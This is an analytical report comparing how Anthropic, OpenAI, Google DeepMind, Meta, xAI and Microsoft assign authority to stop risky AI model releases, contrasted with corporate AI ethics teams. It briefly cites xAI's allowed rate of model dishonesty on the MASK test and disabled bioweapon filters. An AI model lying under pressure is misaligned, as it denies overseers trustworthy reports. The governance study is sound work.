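- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead first.
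- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then wait until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress and even faster progress seems likely. Both delay clauses also depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. The most likely case is a close race in which some competitors are careless. Neither clause applies in that case, so the RSO has no rule that requires a pause.

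Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it can still choose to pause, and it now promises to "strongly consider" pausing even when no clause requires it. On 30 November 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposes. The RSO could have cited the old pledge to leaders who did not want to pause, but a voluntary pause depends on their wanting it.

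The old pledge was less firm than it could seem, because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

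The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since the finding could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This was becoming a practical problem by 10 February 2026, when Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the duty to present an affirmative case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model that crossed it. The evidence on biological risks was no clearer, because a slow laboratory study produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models were already available by then.

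Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting high risk will draw less reaction than a broken pledge would have. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They value the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining why Anthropic went ahead.

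I think the rewrite leaves the RSO with a more honest job and a weaker hand.

An officer who wants to refuse approval must now persuade the chief executive that an argument is too weak or that the benefits are too small, and reasonable people can disagree about both.

### A co-founder with another job

Both known holders of the post have been co-founders with other executive jobs. The first was Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024, as Anthropic announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic seems not to have announced a change since, so Kaplan presumably still holds the post. The policy does not name the officer, so Anthropic could appoint someone else without revising it.

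As a co-founder, Kaplan has standing that an outside hire would take years to acquire. He can judge the technical evidence himself, so colleagues cannot easily dismiss his objections as uninformed. He would also be hard to push aside. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, a company whose initial members are the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Those votes do not elect the majority of the board, which the LTBT generally chooses, but they give each co-founder more influence than an ordinary employee has.

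The same facts count against his independence. As chief science officer, he has a professional interest in the success of the research whose risks he must assess, and as a co-founder, he has built the company with the chief executive whose plans he may have to refuse. A second signature is most useful when the signatories see things differently, and two founders may well overlook the same risks. He also has to divide his time between this role and another demanding job.

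A co-founder is a reasonable choice for a company that doesn't want the officer's refusals overruled, but the arrangement is less suited to making refusals likely. An officer with no product or research duties, protected from dismissal by the board, might be both more willing to refuse and harder to overrule, but Anthropic has not tried that.

### The staff behind the officer

When Kaplan took over, Anthropic was also hiring a dedicated Head of Responsible Scaling, according to AI Productivity, a technology site. The policy gives the decision rights to the RSO and does not mention the Head of Responsible Scaling. In that respect, the new post is more like OpenAI's Head of Preparedness than the RSO is.

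An undated Anthropic advertisement, *Risk Manager, Responsible Scaling Team*, gives an idea of the daily work. The risk manager tracks whatever might stop the company from meeting its commitments, helps develop and test the policy's governance, and helps the RSO brief the executive team. The manager also runs "fire drills", of the kind OpenAI cut back in 2025, to find weak points in the RSP's procedures.

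A part-time RSO depends heavily on this team. If the team misses or understates a problem, the RSO may approve a plan that a better-informed person would have stopped.

### What the compliance checks caught

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed four lapses:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, having used the time to improve them.
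- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the required safety buffer, a margin intended to allow for models trained with six times as much effective computing power.

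Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing techniques were a more serious problem than the late evaluations, which have attracted attention because the figure is so precise. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, but Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. It began to track such gaps systematically.

In two of the cases, Anthropic responded partly by loosening the rule. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that the old deadline led to rushed work, and it replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement because nobody could measure the buffer reliably. Both changes are defensible. But the RSO can propose changes to the policy as well as enforce it, so an awkward rule may be rewritten when a more independent officer would have insisted on compliance.

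The review shows that Anthropic could detect departures from its written testing procedures and was willing to publish them. A later lapse suggests it was worse at noticing when a safeguard had stopped working. In August 2026 it disclosed running 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is.

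Anthropic disclosed the problem in a Risk Report, so the new reporting duty did help make it public. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

### Compared with OpenAI

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence? | Internal specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months | Staff prepare reports for each covered release |
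| Who recommends? | Internal reviewers and usually outside experts comment; there is no standing panel | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the RSO together | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who else must approve? | The board and the LTBT, if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody |
| Who can overrule the decision? | The policy has no specific clause; the board presumably can under its general powers | The board |
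| What does the board receive? | The decision, the Risk Report and internal feedback, without having to ask | Information that it requests |
| Who changes the rules? | The chief executive and the RSO propose; the board approves after consulting the LTBT | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides, subject to the board |

Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model and the company's specialists think its safeguards are too weak. At OpenAI, the chief executive can go ahead unless the board intervenes. At Anthropic, the chief executive must first persuade the RSO. If the RSO agrees to the release, the specialists cannot block it, but their criticism of the Risk Report still goes to the board and the LTBT.

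## Who does this job at other AI companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft all test their models for dangerous capabilities under published safety frameworks. Anthropic requires both a safety officer and the chief executive to approve a release, and none of these four companies has published a similar rule. At Google DeepMind a committee approves releases, and at Meta the executive in charge of building the models decides. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, assigns each risk to an "owner" but does not say who decides on a release. Microsoft leaves the decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme.

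Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and these four companies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six others with published frameworks: Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

### Google DeepMind: approval by a committee

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April, and that was still the newest version on the company's *Frontier Safety* page in July.

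Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, staff build safeguards against the relevant danger, test them and estimate the residual risk. They support the estimate with a safety case. The company releases the model "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". In April it added a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. Models in that tier need the same approval but not a safety case.

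The rule also covers high-risk uses inside the company of models that could greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control. It does not cover further training, so a committee could not rely on it to stop a training run it thought too dangerous.

This is a written power to stop a release, because the release has to wait for someone's agreement, but the framework doesn't specify whose. In the one-paragraph governance section, Google DeepMind describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures" and says it has clearly allocated responsibilities, but it names no post or committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, calls the section "thin" and criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

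According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), a body called the Launch Review forum "approves model releases" at Google DeepMind, while other reviews deal with the many applications built on the models. Google also has an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Futures Council, which brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company. Google says the council complements the launch reviews but does not say that it hears appeals from them. The Launch Review forum is probably all or part of the framework's "governance function", although Google does not connect the two.

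How much power this gives a safety specialist depends on rules that Google has not published. Each member has something close to a veto if the forum's decisions must be unanimous, but if the chair has the final say, as in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the others only advise. Google has not said who sits on the forum or whether the chief executive can overrule it. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, would be an obvious member, but the framework gives her post no role.

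A committee keeps its power if the company dismisses or reassigns one member, which is an advantage over a single officer. But nobody outside the company can tell who was responsible for a bad decision.

The forum also has few fixed rules for judging whether a risk is acceptable. It can consider whether other companies' models are similarly capable and less well protected. The governance function can also let a small group of trusted testers use a model before the company has finished assessing its capabilities, if it considers the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", so it matters a good deal who makes them.

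### Meta: the executive who builds the models

On 8 April 2026, the day it released its new model Muse Spark, Meta announced its current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). An earlier version described a centralised review involving "senior decision-makers". The current version keeps that review and gives specific duties to two posts, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

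Among these four companies, Meta's director has the job closest to that of OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. The director is responsible for risk assessments, safeguards, the "preparedness reports" that Meta publishes with its models, and updates to the framework. Meta does not name the person who holds the post.

The two post-holders first rate the risk a model would pose without safeguards as moderate or lower, high, or critical. Meta may deploy a model rated high or critical only if safeguards reduce the risk to the moderate level. If the rating is critical, Meta must also bring the risk under control before it continues development. The director is entitled to take part in the rating process, but Meta does not explain what happens if the two post-holders disagree.

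Meta is inconsistent about who makes the release decision. In one passage, "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. In another, the Chief AI Officer must approve deployment. The two passages are consistent if the director can send a model back for more work but only the Chief AI Officer can approve its release. The director could then hold up a release only for as long as the Chief AI Officer allowed, since the director works under that officer's supervision.

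Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, the team that created Muse Spark, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). This gives him a conflict of interest, because he must approve releases and his own team needs something to release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a similar conflict, but he shares the decision with the chief executive. Under Meta's framework, Wang's approval is enough, provided that he has consulted the relevant teams. One benefit of combining the roles is that if Wang takes a warning seriously, he can change the model, the safeguards or the schedule without having to persuade another department.

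Meta has some checks around this executive. Every new launch goes through a mandatory risk review. A separate internal governance function periodically examines how Meta manages risk, and the board oversees product and regulatory compliance. Meta does not say whether any of these can reverse a release decision. It also does not give the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a part in the process, though he can presumably overrule an executive he employs.

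Meta's framework is stronger on resources. It requires Wang, the Chief AI Officer, to ensure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk work. Meta thus puts the duty on the executive who controls the resources, whereas Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing them. The director can cite this published commitment when asking for more computing power. But Wang himself would judge whether he had met it, and any computing power he gave to safety tests would be unavailable for training.

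Meta employees' reports of non-compliance go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director. Wang would therefore receive a complaint about a release Wang had approved, but so would the governance function. Meta was still developing these reporting rules in April. It promised to let employees report anonymously and to protect them from retaliation.

Outsiders may learn more about individual decisions at Meta than at Google DeepMind. Meta has promised that each preparedness report will explain why it deployed the model and describe the internal process that recommended doing so. It would help show whether the director's view carries weight if a report identified who recommended the release and on what evidence.

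### xAI: owners without a release decision

xAI uses a term from corporate risk management. A "risk owner" is the person answerable for keeping a particular risk under control. In a first draft of its framework, in February 2025, xAI (2025) said it intended to appoint such owners and gave an example, with one for weapons of mass destruction, one for cyber risks and one for loss of control. If xAI had followed this plan and published the names, anyone could have known whom to ask about the danger of a cyberattack.

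The company has since revised the idea three times:

- In August 2025 xAI (2025) kept the owners but dropped the three areas. It also softened its emergency procedure. In the draft, it "would" shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. From August, it "may" do so.
- In December 2025 xAI (2025) gave the owners more to do. They had to carry out periodic audits "to enforce framework implementation" and watch for critical incidents.
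- In June 2026 xAI (2026) removed the audits from their duties. The owners now appear only in the section on incident reporting, where their job is to reduce the risks assigned to them and watch for incidents.

The audit duty was the owners' closest match to a preparedness role, because it gave them a reason to check whether colleagues had followed the rules. xAI now refers instead to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", so other staff may be doing the same work.

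None of the four texts gives a risk owner authority over a release. The June version says xAI will develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This condition sounds strict, and it covers more than Google DeepMind's rule because it includes development. But xAI does not say who makes that determination or who can dispute or overrule it. A risk owner might have the deciding say over a release, or might not be told about it before it is announced.

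The August and December 2025 versions gave staff numerical limits. xAI's conditions for deployment included that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and that it be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was very generous, but a risk owner could have shown that a model exceeded it. xAI dropped both figures in June and now relies on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. This is a reasonable method, and OpenAI uses it too, but it matters more who makes the judgment.

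Staff changes make it even harder to tell who does the job. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). By then six of the twelve founders had left. xAI's framework, issued four months later, does not name a successor.

Former employees have made more serious claims. One told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The same person said that Elon Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the engineer Devin Kim alleges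 that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. The first account is anonymous and the second is an untested allegation. Neither establishes that the risk owners had no influence, but both are hard to reconcile with their having much.

### Microsoft: executives decide on a recommendation

Microsoft's main safety framework is its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company updated in February. OpenAI uses the same title for its compliance document.

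Microsoft first tests its models' general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, at several points from early training to deployment. If a model performs at the frontier, staff test it directly for dangerous capabilities and rate each one low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating leads to further review and stronger safeguards. Staff then test the model again to see whether the rating has fallen to medium or below.

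The "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, receive the results and make the final decision. The accompanying recommendation must include arguments that the safeguards have lowered the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use it securely. The executives must also be satisfied that staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can really do.

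Microsoft gives a smaller decision, whether to bring in outside evaluators, to internal experts who are independent of the development team. The developers therefore cannot avoid an outside test simply by declining to arrange one.

Microsoft has also made the firmest promise of the four companies to stop. If it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until its methods improve. Anthropic dropped a similar commitment in the same month. Microsoft does not say who would decide that a risk had passed this point, but it would most likely be the executives who decide on deployment.

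Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) identifies Natasha Crampton as the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer. Under the framework, she reviews every change to the company's practices before Microsoft adopts it. She may also be one of the executives who decide on releases, or their delegate, but the framework does not specify this. Her role covers more than catastrophic risk, because Microsoft's responsible AI principles also include fairness, privacy and inclusiveness.

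Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* web page describes a "central pre-release oversight process" that checks whether teams have dealt with the risks. The framework adds independent internal audit and board oversight. Neither document gives the auditors the right to delay a launch.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal covered in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), sets out how Microsoft's models should behave, for example by accepting shutdown. But it does not create an officer position or give any employee power over a release.

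### Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Amazon does much of the same work. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Staff test models against these thresholds before deployment. In its submission to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme in which companies describe how they manage risk, Amazon says it uses the thresholds to classify the risks of its Nova models. Nvidia's equivalent document is the Frontier AI Risk Assessment. Such tests do not show who makes the final decision on a release.

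METR's list does not include Mistral, the leading European developer, or the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The list predates the 2026 revisions of several frameworks, and a company can manage these risks without publishing how, so their absence is only weak evidence that nobody there does the job.

Independent graders have looked at these four. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains grades for nine companies, published in July. Seven outside reviewers assigned them, mainly on the basis of public policies, research and news reports, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). For governance and accountability the grades were:

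- Anthropic: B
- OpenAI: C
- Google DeepMind: C-
- Meta: D+
- Alibaba: D-
- xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral: F

The reviewers did not grade Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia.

These grades partly reflect how much a company discloses. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. Disclosure cannot fully explain the grades, however, because Z.ai answered the survey and still received an F, slightly below Alibaba's score.

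Anthropic was the only company graded higher for governance than for its safety framework. xAI got a D for its framework and an F for governance. This fits the June text, in which xAI describes its risk assessment at length and its governance in a few lines.

An earlier assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), measured twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It covered what the companies had committed to do. Neither this method nor the index can show whether a safety officer's objection would delay a launch.

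### The arrangements compared

The table compares the four companies that have published enough detail about how they govern risk. "Not stated" means the documents discussed above leave the point unclear, though the company may well have an internal rule.

| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which posts have a role? | None named in the framework | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk | "Risk owners", not identified | Executive Officers; Chief Responsible AI Officer for changes to the framework |
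| Does a committee decide? | Yes, the Launch Review forum | No; reviewers from several fields advise | Not stated | Not stated; a group of executives decides |
| Who makes the release decision? | The Launch Review forum | The Chief AI Officer; one passage also allows the director to | Not stated | The Executive Officers or their delegates |
| Who can overrule it? | Not stated | Not stated; the board has general oversight | Not stated | Not stated; the board has general oversight |
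| Who can stop a release? | The "appropriate governance function", by withholding approval | The Chief AI Officer, by withholding approval; possibly the director, provisionally | The company, if it finds the risk unacceptable; no person named | The Executive Officers, by withholding approval |

Only Meta has a title closely comparable to Head of Preparedness, though Microsoft has a post that might count despite its much wider field. The work is more common than the title. Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft all assess severe risks and the safeguards against them, the last three without a post like OpenAI's. Amazon's tests cover at least part of the same work.

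Three of the four companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, give an identifiable person or body written power to stop a release by withholding approval. In each case, that power belongs to whoever makes the release decision. None of the four clearly gives a preparedness specialist who disagrees with the decision-maker a separate right to refuse. Meta's director comes closest to having one, under one reading of an inconsistent text.

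The companies that make the broadest promises also tend to be the least clear about who must carry them out. xAI says it will not develop, release or use a model whose risks are unacceptable, and Microsoft says it will pause development when it cannot control a risk. Neither says who would judge that a risk had reached that point. Google DeepMind's approval rule is narrower, but a known forum approves its releases. If a model is dangerous during training, an employee at xAI or Microsoft could cite a rule but could not tell from the published text who had to apply it.

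## How preparedness work differs from research ethics teams

Technology companies employed people to study the harms of AI well before any of them had a preparedness role. By 2020 Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) each had a research ethics team. Such teams study the social and ethical effects of AI, such as bias and loss of privacy, and usually advise product teams from outside the release process. Researchers have since interviewed dozens of people who do this work, many of whom said colleagues were free to ignore their advice.

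The table compares a typical team of each kind.

| Question | Preparedness team | Research ethics team |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms does it study? | Rare catastrophes, such as biological attacks or large-scale hacking | Everyday harms to particular people or groups, such as bias, loss of privacy and unexplained decisions |
| What evidence does it produce? | Tests of dangerous capabilities against thresholds set in advance, and tests of safeguards | Audits, user research and academic papers, seldom with an agreed pass mark |
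| When does it become involved? | During development and before each major release | Often after the model has been trained, sometimes at the design stage |
| Who acts on its findings? | The chief executive or another senior decision-maker | Usually a product manager |
| What happens if they ignore it? | They have to overrule a written finding made under a published policy | Often nothing, unless a journalist, regulator or customer notices |

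### One model, two findings

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in six weeks, and its preparedness team finds that the model can help a novice make a known biological threat, which OpenAI's framework would class as High capability. Under such a framework, the launch has to wait until engineers have built and tested adequate safeguards. The product manager can dispute the test results, but not whether help with biological weapons is a reason to wait. If the company's advisers think the safeguards are inadequate, the chief executive can still approve them, but only by rejecting the advisers' written advice.

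Meanwhile, the company's ethics team tests the same model as a tool for screening job applications and finds that it ranks older applicants below younger ones with the same qualifications. The team reports this to the product manager and recommends collecting better data, which would take two months. The manager asks how small the gap has to be, but the team has no official figure. The manager may pay for the data, launch with a warning to customers, or launch on schedule without changes. None of these choices breaks a company rule, although the legal department might object.

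The ethics team's finding may be at least as strong as the preparedness team's, because the ethics team measured a harm in the product itself, while the preparedness team inferred from a test what an attacker might do. But the company agreed beforehand how it would respond to the preparedness team's finding. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes engineers who responded to fairness tests by asking "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer or legal standard.

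Preparedness thresholds are less exact than this contrast implies, because OpenAI makes a holistic judgement about whether one has been crossed. But it has written down who makes that judgement and what should happen next. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 75% for its protocols on go or no-go decisions, deducting marks partly because OpenAI was unclear about when it would revisit them.

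A company could give an ethics finding the same force as a preparedness finding. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and sent any "sensitive use" to a committee for approval. At such a company, a biased hiring tool could be as hard to launch as a model with dangerous biological capabilities. But most interviewees described an informal process that depended on who they knew and how persuasive they were.

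### What ethics staff told interviewers

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission, and did fieldwork in the industry. The interviewees struggled to say where in a company ethics belonged, because it overlapped with the work of legal, policy, safety, research and product departments. They also felt that their proposals must not cost the company much. A senior research leader said that if colleagues saw a process as a roadblock without value, they "literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

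*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found similar problems among people who worked closely with product, policy or legal teams, so ethics staff's distance from the products is unlikely to be the only cause. Its 26 interviewees came from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, and none had a job that was solely research. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers outside their official jobs. Most often, their organisations acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. Some interviewees therefore asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

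Ethics specialists also found it hard to demonstrate success. Product teams measured clicks, new users and revenue, and preventing harm doesn't increase any of these. Several people Rakova and colleagues interviewed argued instead that fixing a problem before launch was cheaper than fixing it afterwards.

Ali and colleagues looked more closely at who could refuse, interviewing 25 people, 21 of them mainly current or former ethics workers, and spending about 40 hours observing industry events. Product managers controlled the time and money for any fix and resisted recommendations that would delay a launch. Ethics staff adapted by looking for allies and choosing their words carefully. One very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

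Reorganisations then broke up the relationships this persuasion depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Another interviewee, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to find a serious problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Preparedness staff may face the same personal risk, but a formal finding at least gives them a reason to speak up that doesn't depend on their own courage.

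These studies are small, and their participants may not be typical. Ali and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely discuss products they decided not to launch, so successful interventions may also be under-reported.

The broader research supports the main finding, however. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other development. Practice has improved in some ways since 2023, with more dedicated posts, more routine fairness tests and, at some companies, compulsory checklists and internal audits. Not every ethics team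 today is therefore as weak as those of 2019.

### The missing study of preparedness staff

There seems to be no comparable interview study of preparedness staff at frontier AI companies. Most of the research that Deng and colleagues review concerns older predictive systems, and they call for studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in particular.

The closest match may be a study of red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to make it fail. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in this work in China. Six worked inside technology companies, and the others included university researchers and staff of independent testing firms. More than half had less than a year's experience. The interviewees described organisations that resisted their work or were slow to act on it, and some harms to vulnerable users came to light only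 after release. This suggests that technical testers can have the same difficulties as ethics staff. But Ren and colleagues studied harmful content rather than catastrophic risks, and few of their interviewees held positions like those on a preparedness team at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The case that preparedness staff have more influence than ethics staff therefore rests mainly on companies' published accounts of their own procedures. This calls for caution because companies also published ethics principles. Ali and colleagues call the gap between such policies and what employees actually do "decoupling". A preparedness team could have the same problem if managers completed the required reports after they had already decided whether and when to launch.

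### How three ethics teams ended

Google's Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, studied the social effects of AI and developed ways to document and audit models. It could choose research topics and advise colleagues, but it could not stop a launch, and its papers needed internal approval. In late 2020, Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She objected and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. In February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security rules, and put an executive, Marian Croak, in charge of its responsible AI work.

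The dispute was about a publication, not a product. Publishing was the team's best way to influence people outside its department, and Google controlled publication too. Two years later, many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's departure as evidence that the job was risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worked much closer to products. It helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles and could recommend changes, but product leaders decided whether to make them. According to a March 2023 report in the newsletter Platformer, the team had about 30 members in 2020, a reorganisation cut it to about seven in 2022, and Microsoft then eliminated it during wider layoffs. Platformer also reported that an executive had told staff the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to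 customers quickly.

The team had also warned that Microsoft's image generator could harm artists' livelihoods. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the product in some countries without adopting the team's proposed remedies. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, but not this team, which helped product teams follow them.

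Meta's Responsible AI team examined problems such as bias in the company's models and training data. It could develop tests and propose changes, but it needed other teams' agreement to carry them out. Meta split up the team in November 2023, as The Information first reported, and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the staff would support this work in their new positions. They may well have become more useful to engineers there, but their new managers were also responsible for shipping products.

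These companies could break up or reorganise their research ethics teams without changing their release rules, because no release depended on the teams' approval. Preparedness work has somewhat more protection. When OpenAI reorganised its preparedness work in July 2026, its framework still required a Capabilities Report for each covered release.

### Close to the product, or at a distance?

People who work close to a product learn about problems earlier. The ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues had good experiences when they joined a project during design, because they could still change its direction. More often, product teams consulted them after training a model, shortly before launch, when any serious criticism meant a delay. Deng and colleagues conclude that responsible AI work lasts longer when companies build it into product reviews and launch gates, since managers under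 pressure tend to drop separate projects first. Preparedness teams already have this advantage, because their tests are a fixed step before release.

The disadvantage is that they share the product team's deadlines and may come to share its outlook. A manager whose promotion depends on launches has a reason to ask for a quicker test or a more favourable reading of the result. The pressure can also be less obvious. Metcalf and colleagues draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, in which NASA's engineers and managers followed reasonable procedures and gradually accepted warning signs as normal. A team that finds small anomalies in one model after another, but never sees a catastrophe, could come to accept those anomalies in the same way.

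Metcalf and colleagues add that NASA had a clear framework for intolerable risks, such as loss of life, whereas technology companies had no formal limits. AI companies have since adopted capability thresholds, which are closer to such limits. But NASA lost the shuttle despite its framework, so thresholds offer little protection if the people who interpret the tests have grown used to warning signs.

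This is a good argument for keeping some reviewers independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each important decision to be challenged, before the company makes it, by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on it going through. The company would record whether it accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of launches stopped, because a good objection may lead to a fix long before anyone needs a veto.

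The usual reply is that people at a distance are easy to ignore, and some evidence supports this. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who answered, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their own company. A director at another large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and denied that ethical problems had come up near a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Complete independence doesn't solve this either. In a survey of algorithm auditors cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% said they had made recommendations that were not implemented.

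Working close to the product gives reviewers information, while independence protects their judgement. A company can provide both if it separates where reviewers work from who controls their careers. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Toyota's "andon cord", which any assembly-line worker, despite working directly on the product, can pull to stop the factory without being punished. A preparedness specialist could likewise sit with the engineers and see every test while someone outside the product organisation set their pay. Some banks have tried a similar arrangement with risk officers.

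Even then, the specialist would need a right to hold up the release. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed were close to products and still had trouble getting anyone to act. When the researchers presented their early findings at a workshop, several of the 13 discussion groups proposed letting people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, veto AI systems, with no other consideration able to override the veto. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, so their support for a veto is not surprising. But most ethics teams did lack this power, and preparedness specialists usually lack it too, because someone more senior decides on release.

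### Who is responsible for mental health?

Rogelberg reported that when Altman advertised for a head of preparedness, he named users' mental health and cybersecurity among the problems the new head would work on. But mental health is not among the three areas that OpenAI's framework tracks. The 2023 version also covered persuasion, which is at least related to how a chatbot can influence a vulnerable person, but OpenAI later removed it.

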